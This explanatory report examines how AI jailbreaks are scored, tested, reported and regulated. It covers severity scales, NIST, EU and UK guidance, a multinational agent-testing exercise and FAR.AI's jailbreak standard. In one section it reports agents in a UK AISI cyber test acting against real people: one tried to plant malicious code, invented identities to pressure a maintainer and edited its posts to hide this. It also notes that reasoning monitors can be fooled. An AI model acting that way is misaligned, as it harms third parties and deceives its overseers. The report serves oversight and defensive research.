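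Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that developers already dispute the severity of what researchers report and decide alone how quickly to fix it. Gleave has a stake in this dispute because he runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks professionally. The process can be one-sided. Anthropic, for example, pays bounties for jailbreaks of its classifiers according to an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion" (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*). That is reasonable for a company spending its own money, but severity ratings made this way would be a poor source of information for a government.

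Some software companies score their own security flaws, which can work if others are able to check the scores. A published CJS rating with four separate scores and the reason for each would be much easier to challenge than the word "minor". Outsiders who have the technique could test capability gain by giving the same tasks to other models. But few outsiders will have the technique, because publishing it would raise its discoverability to the maximum. An organization trusted by both sides, such as CAISI or UK AISI, would have to check the rating in private and publish the score.

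Resilient Cyber goes further and proposes moving the scale to an independent body, preferably OWASP. Its author discloses being a founding member of OWASP's scoring project. The project's other founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so the move would at least bring governments and developers together.

### A baseline that keeps moving

As the Log4Shell example shows, a CJS rating is correct only for a particular date. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that cyber capabilities that are advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice. A rating without a date or a list of the tools the scorer used for comparison will soon be impossible to interpret.

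It is less clear whose tools should count toward the baseline. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. Anthropic compares a jailbreak with "widely available" models, and in June those included its own Claude Opus 4.8. A company that releases a more capable model therefore lowers the severity rating of later jailbreaks, including jailbreaks of its own products. If every developer uses this baseline, each release can be judged harmless compared with the last one while the help available to attackers keeps growing.

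Anthropic would presumably reply that a rating is only meant to measure whether fixing one jailbreak would hinder attackers today. If five other models offer the same help, fixing it would not. That is a good reason to use a moving baseline when deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But a government that wants to know how dangerous AI models have become overall needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed in a chosen year. Scorers could easily report ratings against both baselines.

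Anthropic also uses the moving baseline to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. Its classifiers are supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. As those models improve, more of these searches should become acceptable, so both the guardrail and the scale for rating its failures will become less strict.

### Harms other than hacking

The scale covers only cyber attacks. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus has no CJS level, although developers have focused much of their effort on biology.

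Capability gain, breadth and discoverability could carry over to biology without much change, but ease of weaponization would need substantial change. In a cyber attack, the model's output can be the weapon, so prompting is a large part of the total effort. Someone with a perfect answer about a virus still needs a laboratory, materials and months of practice. A biological version of the scale would have to include that work, or every jailbreak that succeeds on the first prompt would look easy to weaponize.

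Starting with cybersecurity alone is still defensible. Its flaws have public records, working scanners and a profession that rates them, so errors in the scale should be easier to notice. 0DIN tried to cover drugs, nerve agents, copyright and censorship with one formula, and ended up giving them all the same weight.

### What a level should lead to

Anthropic's draft does not tie severity levels to required responses. A developer that rates a jailbreak CJS-3 does not have to fix it within a certain time, tell anyone about it or withdraw the model. In June, officials and Anthropic disagreed about what response was required. Two sides that accept a rating of CJS-2 can still disagree about whether 90 minutes is a reasonable deadline.

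CVSS does not set deadlines either. Governments and companies set their own, so a hospital and a games studio can respond differently to the same flaw. According to CrowdSec, CISA's current directive gives federal agencies 72 hours to fix the highest-risk flaws if attackers are exploiting them and the affected systems are exposed to the internet.

A deadline for jailbreaks would need similar conditions. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique poses a very different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model with access to a company's working systems. A government could give a developer a week to fix a CJS-3 jailbreak in a chatbot, but only a day if the model can act on its own or if criminals already have the technique. It would also have to say who may order a shutdown if the developer misses the deadline.

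## Official standards and guidance, and what they leave open

No government appears to have adopted a scale for rating jailbreaks, but public bodies have issued plenty of other guidance on testing AI models since 2024. In this field, "standard" can mean a shared vocabulary, a shared procedure or a shared pass mark. Suppose several bookshops want to compare how well their chatbots avoid spoilers. Their vocabulary would define what counts as a spoiler. Their procedure would set who tries to extract the murderers' names, for how long and from which novels. Their pass mark might require them to withdraw any chatbot that gives away more than two names. A pass mark means little without a procedure, because a shop could pass by testing its chatbot for only five minutes.

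Governments have made the most progress on vocabulary. Their procedures mostly concern what models can do, and no government appears to have published a pass mark for guardrails.

### Names for attacks and defences

On 9 November 2026 NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. It is open for comment until 18 December. Hamin's four co-authors include Apostol Vassilev, who wrote the proof about fixed guardrails, and Xander Davies of UK AISI.

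The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also covers mitigations and has a glossary. It builds on an older NIST series, but NIST (2026) says this edition focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them.

Distinctions like these affect what a test score means. A customer who words a question cleverly is attacking the bookseller's chatbot directly. A publisher could hide an instruction in the text of a rival's novel, so that the chatbot gives away the ending to customers who didn't ask for it. A classifier that reads only customers' questions would miss the hidden instruction. If a developer reports that its guardrails stopped 95% of attacks, readers need to know which kinds of attack it tried and how much the testers knew about the guardrails.

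NIST presents the taxonomy as a basis for later standards and practice guides. Shared terms alone do not determine how long testers should keep trying, or how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal.

### Guidance on misuse and on running tests

The US AI Safety Institute published drafts of NIST AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance on deliberate misuse, in July 2024 and January 2025. The first draft covered help with weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks, deception, and sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. It left out bias, discrimination and hallucination, which is when a model makes things up.

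CDT and Data & Society, two American nonprofits that belonged to the institute's consortium, objected to those omissions in their comments on the first draft. They argued that people can deliberately use a model to discriminate, and that guardrails can also treat groups unequally. They cited evidence that automated filters disproportionately remove images of LGBTQ+ people. A single false positive rate for all users would hide this kind of disparity.

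Their other requests bear more directly on measurement:

- Red teams should include experts on the harm in question, learn the common ways past guardrails, and test models in realistic settings.
- Developers should tell businesses that build on a model how fragile its guardrails become once somebody adapts it.
- Developers should explain how uncertain their results are when they use a proxy, such as measuring deception by how well a model bluffs at poker.
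- The institute should give clearer guidance on how developers decide how much risk is tolerable, and press them to be open about it.

The last request would help most with release decisions, where developers still choose their own thresholds. Extending the guidance to discrimination would be harder, because testers would first have to agree on which answers are discriminatory. Artificial Analysis left bias out of its index for a similar reason.

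A separate NIST document, AI 800-2, released as a draft in January 2026, covers how to run automated benchmarks. That July, the international network used the draft as the basis for its own best-practice document, written particularly for outside evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute, the network's document covers the settings used to generate a model's answers and the criteria for scoring them, because two labs can compare results only if they know both. It also covers keeping logs and finding common bugs.

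France's institute published a companion piece on what to do when time and money are short. It advises evaluators to first establish which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go further only if those find something. Guardrail testers could use this advice. If a developer will release a model whether testers need one hour or ten to break its guardrails, there is little reason to pay for a test precise enough to tell the difference.

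NIST has also begun to run its own tests. Its AI Technology Evaluation platform, launched in July 2026, uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Keeping the data private should stop developers from training on the questions, but the grades apparently measure capabilities rather than guardrails.

### Nine institutes run the same test

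Nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States, have tried out a shared procedure for testing how safely AI agents behave (*International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). UK AISI led the half of the exercise on cyber attacks, and Singapore's institute led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

For Singapore's half, the institutes assembled 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight languages, including French and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. The rest were innocent requests that were vague or risky, such as a request to post a batch of messages, one of which contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so nobody could lose money or data.

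An agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright, and it failed a harmless task if it refused. The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one about 23%. These figures partly measure competence, because an agent could also fail a vague or risky task because it couldn't use its tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless English-language tasks.

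Seah and colleagues were more interested in the method than the scores, and the method had several problems. People and two AI graders each judged whether the agents had passed. People disagreed with the larger grader on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with the smaller one on 23% to 41%. The smaller grader's developer offers it only for English. In FAR.AI's test of jailbreaks, by comparison, the automated graders disagreed with the first human labels on 14% of answers. Agents are probably harder to grade because the grader has to follow a series of actions.

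The AI graders were usually more lenient than people. In one task, they judged a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one harmless. When some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed them for starting, but some AI graders passed them because they had not finished. For Mandarin Chinese, though, both AI graders were stricter than people.

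Annotators also disagreed with each other. They could not always settle whether a task was malicious, for example whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some forced every answer into a pass or a fail, while others often marked answers as impossible to assess. The exercise excluded those answers when calculating how often graders and people disagreed, which can change the results considerably. Suppose an AI grader and the annotators disagree on 40 of 156 answers, a rate of 26%. If another institute uses the same grader but marks 20 of those 40 answers as impossible to assess, its rate is 20 out of 136, or 15%, and its grader would seem much better.

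Many of the differences between languages may be due to chance. A pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 54% (Wilson method). The institutes also ran each combination of model and language only once. Translation errors added to the uncertainty, as when a name sometimes changed in the task but not in the tool the agent needed to complete it.

South Korea's institute changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect on safety. France's institute noticed that the AI graders had to work out whether each task was malicious, though the testers already knew. It wrote new instructions without that step, which might have prevented the mistake about the stolen accounts.

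Singapore's institute ran the main tests for all the institutes and gave the others a shared labelling guide, so most of these disagreements arose after the agents had finished. If nine institutes had each run their own tests, the results would probably have varied more. Kelly's hope that an institute in London could read a result from Tokyo as its own was therefore still some way from being met. Seah and colleagues also used a simple setup with minimal guardrails, so the exercise does not show whether institutes would agree about the classifiers and account bans around a commercial model.

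### Agents that acted against real people

UK AISI had to revise its procedure in the summer of 2026. It was comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which an agent practises hacking, in a total of 122 runs with seven models. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, the institute had stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

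AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

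The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's came from a single run, so Mythos 5's came from the other 9 runs, which is 21% of the 43 it was in. The Wilson formula would give a range of about 11% to 35%, but it assumes that the runs are independent, and these were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. A few connected events could therefore account for most of the 21%.

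None of the agents broke out of the test environment. The institute had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both choices were common practice in capability tests. The agents also had no instructions about what they must not do online. The institute's technical report lists this as one of five possible factors, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Another was that mistakes in some task prompts made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge.

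The AI Security Institute (AISI) could not establish how far the agents understood that their targets were real. An agent that thought it was attacking fictional people in a simulation would be reckless, but one that knew its targets were real would be much more worrying. On 23 October, AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that it had made all three, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing:

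- *Internet access* is under tighter control. Staff now have to justify granting it, where previously they granted it by default in cyber tests of this kind.
- *Monitoring* takes place while a test is running, so that staff can block an action before it does damage. In July only general security monitoring had caught the problem, three days after it began.
- *Test design* assumes that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. The institute also planned extra checks that each task is solvable in the intended way.

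These changes make the tests safer but also change what they measure. An agent with restricted internet access may do worse than one that can download any tool. If a model's hacking score in November is lower than its predecessor's in June, part of the difference may come from the new restrictions. The institute can check this by running an older model under the new rules.

### The American advice on incidents

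UK AISI's incident was one of several in which agents did things during tests that their operators had not intended. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) groups the practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes them as a response to "rogue" agents, but the agencies use a more careful term.

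They define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The limits can be implicit, so the events in London would qualify even though nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. A *near-miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

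Several practices that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend would have helped UK AISI during its incident in July. The agencies advise testers to spell out an agent's task and its limits, to allow connections only to an approved list of sites where possible, and to keep agents from communicating except through intended channels. They also recommend building the means to stop an agent quickly and running incident drills. The last two practices are to notify the government and to share information publicly. UK AISI disclosed its incident in August.

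The definition has an important limit for guardrails, because an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If somebody jailbreaks an agent and orders it to break into a company, the break-in would presumably not be a control incident, however much damage it did. The agencies also want organisations to score the severity of incidents, but leave a common scoring method to future work. Two companies could therefore follow the advice and rate the same event differently, which is also a risk with the industry's draft scales for jailbreaks.

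### Whether the American framework tests guardrails

The White House framework that followed the June 2026 executive order tests capabilities, as far as public descriptions show. Stanciuc describes its tests as cybersecurity assessments that measure a model's offensive abilities before release, and does not mention tests of how hard it is to get past a model's guardrails. Two models that hack equally well would presumably get the same result, even if one had excellent guardrails and the other had none. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot rule out that it includes some guardrail tests.

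The US government does test guardrails in other ways. CAISI examined Fable 5's guardrails during the suspension in June, and Anthropic has since promised early access to the guardrails on its most capable models. But these arrangements depend on agreements with individual companies. CAISI took on new voluntary evaluations after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, but Cybersecurity Dive found it unclear which testing standards the center would use.

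### What European law adds

The European Union has gone furthest towards making guardrail tests compulsory. Signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies to developers of the most capable models. Developers who sign it commit to using mitigations that can withstand pressure such as jailbreaking, and to testing them. The tests have to cover whether the mitigations work as planned, how somebody could get round them, and whether they may become less effective in future.

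Under the AI Act, the European Commission can enforce the rules for these models from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The code makes testing a duty but leaves most of the measurement to the developer. It does not specify how many hours a red team must spend or what share of attacks guardrails must stop. Developers define their own risk levels, decide which are acceptable, and explain their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, which nobody can do under UK AISI's voluntary *Principles*. If the office makes these challenges consistently and publishes them, they might over time produce something like a pass mark.

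Formal standards bodies have not filled the gap. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a company can be certified without anyone measuring how hard its guardrails are to break. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the AI Act, but that work concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, more than general-purpose models.

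### The missing pass mark

The table gathers these documents, along with NIST's draft guidance on uplift.

| Document | Status | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, on misuse | Public drafts in 2024 and 2025, voluntary | Objectives and practices for managing misuse | How much risk is tolerable |
| NIST AI 800-2, on benchmarks | Draft in January 2026, voluntary | How to run automated benchmarks | How to test guardrails against attackers who adapt |
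| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Draft, comments until 18 December 2026 | Names for attacks, attackers and mitigations | How well a mitigation must work |
| NIST's guidance on uplift | Draft, comments until 22 February 2027 | How to measure uplift | How hard guardrails are to break |
| AI Technology Evaluation | Launched July 2026 | Exclusive data for grading performance in selected areas | How hard guardrails are to break |
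| White House testing framework | Final since August 2026, unpublished, voluntary | Tests of hacking ability | Apparently, whether guardrails hold |
| US incident practices | Issued October 2026, voluntary | Definitions and ten practices for agents that exceed their limits | A common severity score, and incidents caused by jailbreaks |
| International network's best practice | Completed July 2026, voluntary | How outside evaluators should choose, run and compare tests | Which guardrails work |
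| EU code of practice | Final since July 2025, voluntary to sign, with a binding law behind it | A duty to test mitigations under attack | Units, effort and acceptable risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Final since 2023, voluntary | How an organisation manages AI | How to test a guardrail |
| CEN and CENELEC standards | Requested in 2023 to support the AI Act | Requirements for high-risk systems | Guardrails on general-purpose models |

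The closest thing to an official pass mark in this list is the NSA director's classified standard for the American cyber assessment, which concerns how well a model can hack. A developer cannot look up in advance how strong its guardrails must be to satisfy the US government.

Britain may eventually help to write a formal standard. On 22 September 2026 the prime minister committed the country to working towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) followed on 12 October. The institute says it is not trying to impose requirements. It hopes to establish good practice with developers first, and that practice could later inform formal standards. That order makes sense while testers disagree about what counts as a failure. Until there is a formal standard, developers outside the EU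 will mostly decide for themselves whether their guardrails are good enough.

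## What developers do, compared with what the guidance asks

Developers explain many of these decisions in two kinds of public document. A safety framework describes which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra guardrails. A system card, published with a new model, describes how the company tested it. UK AISI's five steps are voluntary, but they are a convenient way to assess both kinds of document. The table uses them to compare Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models resisted every attack in FAR.AI's July 2026 test.

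| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for the guardrails | A list of cyber requests, from prohibited to benign, that the classifiers should block or allow | Refusal of "disallowed cyber assistance", with a stricter boundary for high-risk users |
| Attackers considered | Include well-resourced attackers | Separate threat modelling, including for biology and chemistry |
| Effort and results in numbers | More than 1,000 hours of bug bounty on Fable 5 without a universal jailbreak | 91.5% of requests refused in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra |
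| Outside testers | UK AISI, CAISI, private red teams and bounty hunters | UK AISI, CAISI, Microsoft and SecureBio |
| Retesting | Operating requirements for keeping Claude 4's guardrails effective | Old jailbreaks and new automated attacks, run on GPT-6 Astra |

Anthropic and OpenAI both have an entry in every row, but the entries are hard to compare because Anthropic reports hours and OpenAI reports a refusal rate.

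OpenAI's *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra* describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer work, then attacking the model with the company's latest automated red-teaming programs. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic published conditions that Claude 4's guardrails have to keep meeting after release. Both practices are useful, but UK AISI asks for a firmer commitment in its fourth step, a plan to reassess the guardrails at regular intervals.

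### Requirements without a limit

UK AISI's first step is for a developer to state whom its guardrails must stop and what they must stop those people from doing. Anthropic's list covers only the second part, because it sorts requests by how dangerous they are, not by who is asking or how hard they try. The list also changes between models. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic writes that the guardrails should block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that the new model will look for vulnerabilities in source code. A request that counted as a jailbreak of Fable 5 may therefore be ordinary use of Fable 5.1, so anyone comparing the two models' scores needs to know which list the testers used.

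In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such attackers are much harder to defend against than the novice with $30,000 in Clymer and colleagues' example. A red team imitating them would need more money, more people and probably more than a month.

The safety frameworks are no more exact. Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has published one that treats advanced cyber attacks as a key risk, and the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares their thresholds. Amazon's, the easiest to picture, describes a model that could help a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Meta's describes the target instead of the attacker, for example a fully patched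 corporate network that the model breaks into without help. Google DeepMind's is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm on a severe scale, but it doesn't specify whose uplift it means or how much would be sufficient.

All of these thresholds help a company decide when a model needs stronger guardrails, but not how long those guardrails should withstand an attack. The Forum admits that developers must use their own judgement to interpret words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which makes it harder to compare companies.

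A developer may publish many test results in a model card without stating which result would have changed its decision. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, graders estimated that the participants' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it.

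### How much testing outsiders can do

UK AISI got further with Fable 5 than Anthropic's mention of "progress" towards a universal jailbreak might suggest. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the institute took a few hours to find a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it could get the model to take several malicious steps in a row with software tools, but not to complete a long attack.

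Those few hours don't show that Fable 5's cyber guardrails were weaker than the biological safeguards that the institute's expert took seven hours to jailbreak in 2025. The results came with a warning against such comparisons. The institute had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so the hours were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards. The warning is clear, but it means readers can't use the number.

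The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives a fuller account of one outside test. SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale on 17 November. SecureBio compared versions of the same model with full guardrails, without the biological classifiers, and without any biological safeguards.

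This arrangement revealed a fault that customers could not have seen. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers make on their orders. GPT-6 Astra had not done this in the same configuration. SecureBio told OpenAI, which provided a version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full guardrails had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have shown that the model's own refusals had nearly disappeared.

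The new version passed the test that had exposed the problem, but that does not prove the fix works, because a model can learn to refuse a particular set of requests without learning to refuse similar ones. SecureBio could have settled this by testing the new version on requests that OpenAI had never seen.

Eighteen days from first access to final report seems fairly typical. The longest continuous access that outside testers had to GPT-5 before release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Testers can find faults in that time, but a patient attacker might keep trying for six months or more.

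### What outsiders found at Google, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek

A developer's documents matter less once outsiders have broken its guardrails cheaply. FAR.AI did this with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Timm and colleagues then used the jailbroken DeepSeek model to draft harmful requests for their leaderboard and to write ten sample answers to each request, from which they compiled the graders' checklists. They chose open-weight models to rate the drafts because proprietary models often refused. A company whose model can reliably help write a test on weapons of mass destruction has not met any sensible requirement, whatever the company promises in its system card.

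Outside researchers have also tested other Chinese models alongside American ones. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) applies one protocol to seven models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8. The protocol combines benchmarks, known jailbreaks, tests in 18 languages and checks against regulations. A common protocol is more useful to a customer choosing between models than seven system cards, each with its own tests.

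Reviewing a company's safety procedures can give a very different impression from attacking its models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave report. SpaceXAI got a D−. That summer, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's model and none in Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The two results do not contradict each other, because the grade covers how a company assesses all kinds of risk, but the attacks are better evidence of whether a guardrail holds.

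### What the institutes may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let CAISI and UK AISI test their guardrails. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute lists both institutes as testers of cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. CAISI also examined the safeguards, and UK AISI tried to get past them. OpenAI gave its outside testers access to versions with the usual filters, versions without filters, and versions not trained to refuse, as UK AISI asks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further work by UK AISI, but that work concerns the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it.

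UK AISI has published its own evaluations of the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, but its guardrail results are harder to link to specific products. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not identify the two systems that took 10 minutes and seven hours to break. The public learned of UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 from Anthropic's launch, and of CAISI's praise from a single sentence by Anthropic.

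The contracts might explain this pattern. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. When CAISI publishes nothing about Fable 5's guardrails, readers can't tell whether a contract forbids publication, officials prefer not to publish, or the center was too busy to write a report. The institutes could fix much of this by publishing a standard agreement that lets them disclose the model, the dates, the effort and the overall result without asking the developer, while keeping the jailbreak itself secret.

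### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

In July 2026, without waiting for governments to set a pass mark, FAR.AI published its own, the Minimal Standard, alongside the leaderboard. It covers cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. To meet it, a developer has to protect its model well enough that no known or easily found version of the 67 jailbreak building blocks in FAR.AI's test can reliably get usable help in these areas. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can meet the standard with defences that several competitors already run in their products and have described in public.

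Failing is therefore strong evidence that a company has neglected something it could have fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 failed even though FAR.AI ran both at their highest reasoning setting, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. Google has since released Gemini 4, so this result may not apply to its newest models.

Passing is much weaker evidence, as FAR.AI itself stresses. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, so a model can pass and still be jailbroken. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's test, but by 3 August Barton-Cooper and Gleave had reported that a universal jailbreak got it to help with cyber attacks. The standard also sets no limit on false positives.

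Timm and colleagues recommend combining several defences, so that if one fails, another can stop the attack. They also advise developers to test combinations of jailbreaks, which often work better than single ones. The Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations discusses similar defences and their weaknesses.

| Defence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the model's reasoning | A program reads the working notes that the user never sees and looks for signs that the model is about to help | A model may learn to write innocent notes while doing something harmful |
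| Monitoring internal signals | A small classifier reads the numbers that the model computes while it prepares an answer | It usually needs retraining for each new model and may miss unfamiliar cases |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate classifiers check what goes in and what comes out, taking the whole conversation into account | They add cost and delay, and can miss disguised requests |
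| Training the model to rank instructions | The model learns to put the developer's rules above anything a user tells it | A few dozen harmful training examples can undo safety training, and too much of it makes a model refuse harmless medical questions |

The first three defences work only on models that the developer runs itself, and they take time to get right. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a layered system with ChatGPT Agent that July, so both had been improving their defences for about a year before FAR.AI's test. The word "minimal" is therefore slightly unfair to a company that starts today, but Google and SpaceXAI had the same year to work on theirs.

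FAR.AI is only partly an outsider, because it tests unreleased models for many of the leading developers and recommends defences in a field where it also does research. But its choice of attacks is public enough for others to challenge, and the difference between hundreds of jailbreaks and none is too large for a small bias to explain.

### What the industry considers unsettled

In its technical reports, the Frontier Model Forum is frank about how little its members can prove. In April 2025 the Forum explained how developers assess dangerous capabilities, but not how to assess whether new safeguards work. Two months later, its report on mitigations listed work still to be done, including standard tests for single guardrails and whole systems, and evidence that guardrails are effective against realistic threats. In February 2026 the Forum still considered measuring the resilience of safeguards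 "an active area of research", and wrote that many safeguards needed more study to confirm that they worked. The Forum's members sell these models and have reason to sound confident, so their doubts deserve to be taken seriously.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a method for showing that a mitigation works, which some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore. They estimate the risk with and without it, using test results and experts' estimates of how many attackers there are and how long they would persist. They then vary each input to see which changes the risk estimate most. The method closely resembles the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, and it also depends on guesses about the number of attackers.

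A red team's results may also depend on test conditions such as its pay, its tools, how fast the system answers and how many requests it may send per hour. Many developers therefore give testers as much access as they expect attackers to have, and sometimes more, so that the results err on the side of caution. That is sensible when a company is making its own decisions, but no one can compare results from companies that give their testers different advantages.

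In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders ask the same questions, so a classifier often needs information about who is asking and what the target is. The Frontier Model Forum notes that company frameworks mostly cover low-skilled attackers, with little on the expert groups that could do the most harm. A guardrail could be very good at preventing help to novices but useless at preventing help to expert groups. The Forum leaves open how to weigh a small amount of help to thousands of novices against a large amount of help to one capable group.

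### Reporting a jailbreak

Testing after release depends partly on outsiders who find jailbreaks and are willing to report them. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the ways outsiders can make these reports.

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Reward and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | Bug bounty for researchers whom the company accepts | Paid, with a non-disclosure agreement that covers even repaired jailbreaks |
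| Anthropic, for cyber attacks with Fable 5 | Open to anyone | Unpaid. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing, and may tell other affected companies |
| OpenAI, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | Bug bounty for researchers whom the company accepts | Paid, with a non-disclosure agreement that covers all findings |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No reward and no promise of action |
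| SpaceXAI | An email address | Outside the company's bounty programme |
| Meta | Vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks | None for jailbreaks |

Anthropic's two programmes are the clearest example of a developer treating jailbreaks differently depending on the type of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The company opened the cyber programme after the government forced Fable 5 off the market over a cyber jailbreak, and nothing similar had happened in biology.

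A better argument for the difference is that if a jailbreak reveals a software flaw, the software's owner can repair it, but nobody can recall instructions for making a virus once they have spread. This justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not preventing a researcher from ever saying that a serious jailbreak existed and took the company four months to fix, or from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

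Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long, interdisciplinary work, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Even if Google is right about the fixes, it would still benefit from knowing about the problem, and a thumbs-down button leaves no room to explain how a jailbreak works.

SpaceXAI's reporting address may not be much better. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply, though one case doesn't show how the company treats every report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages developers from answering, because a written record of a known danger could help prove negligence.

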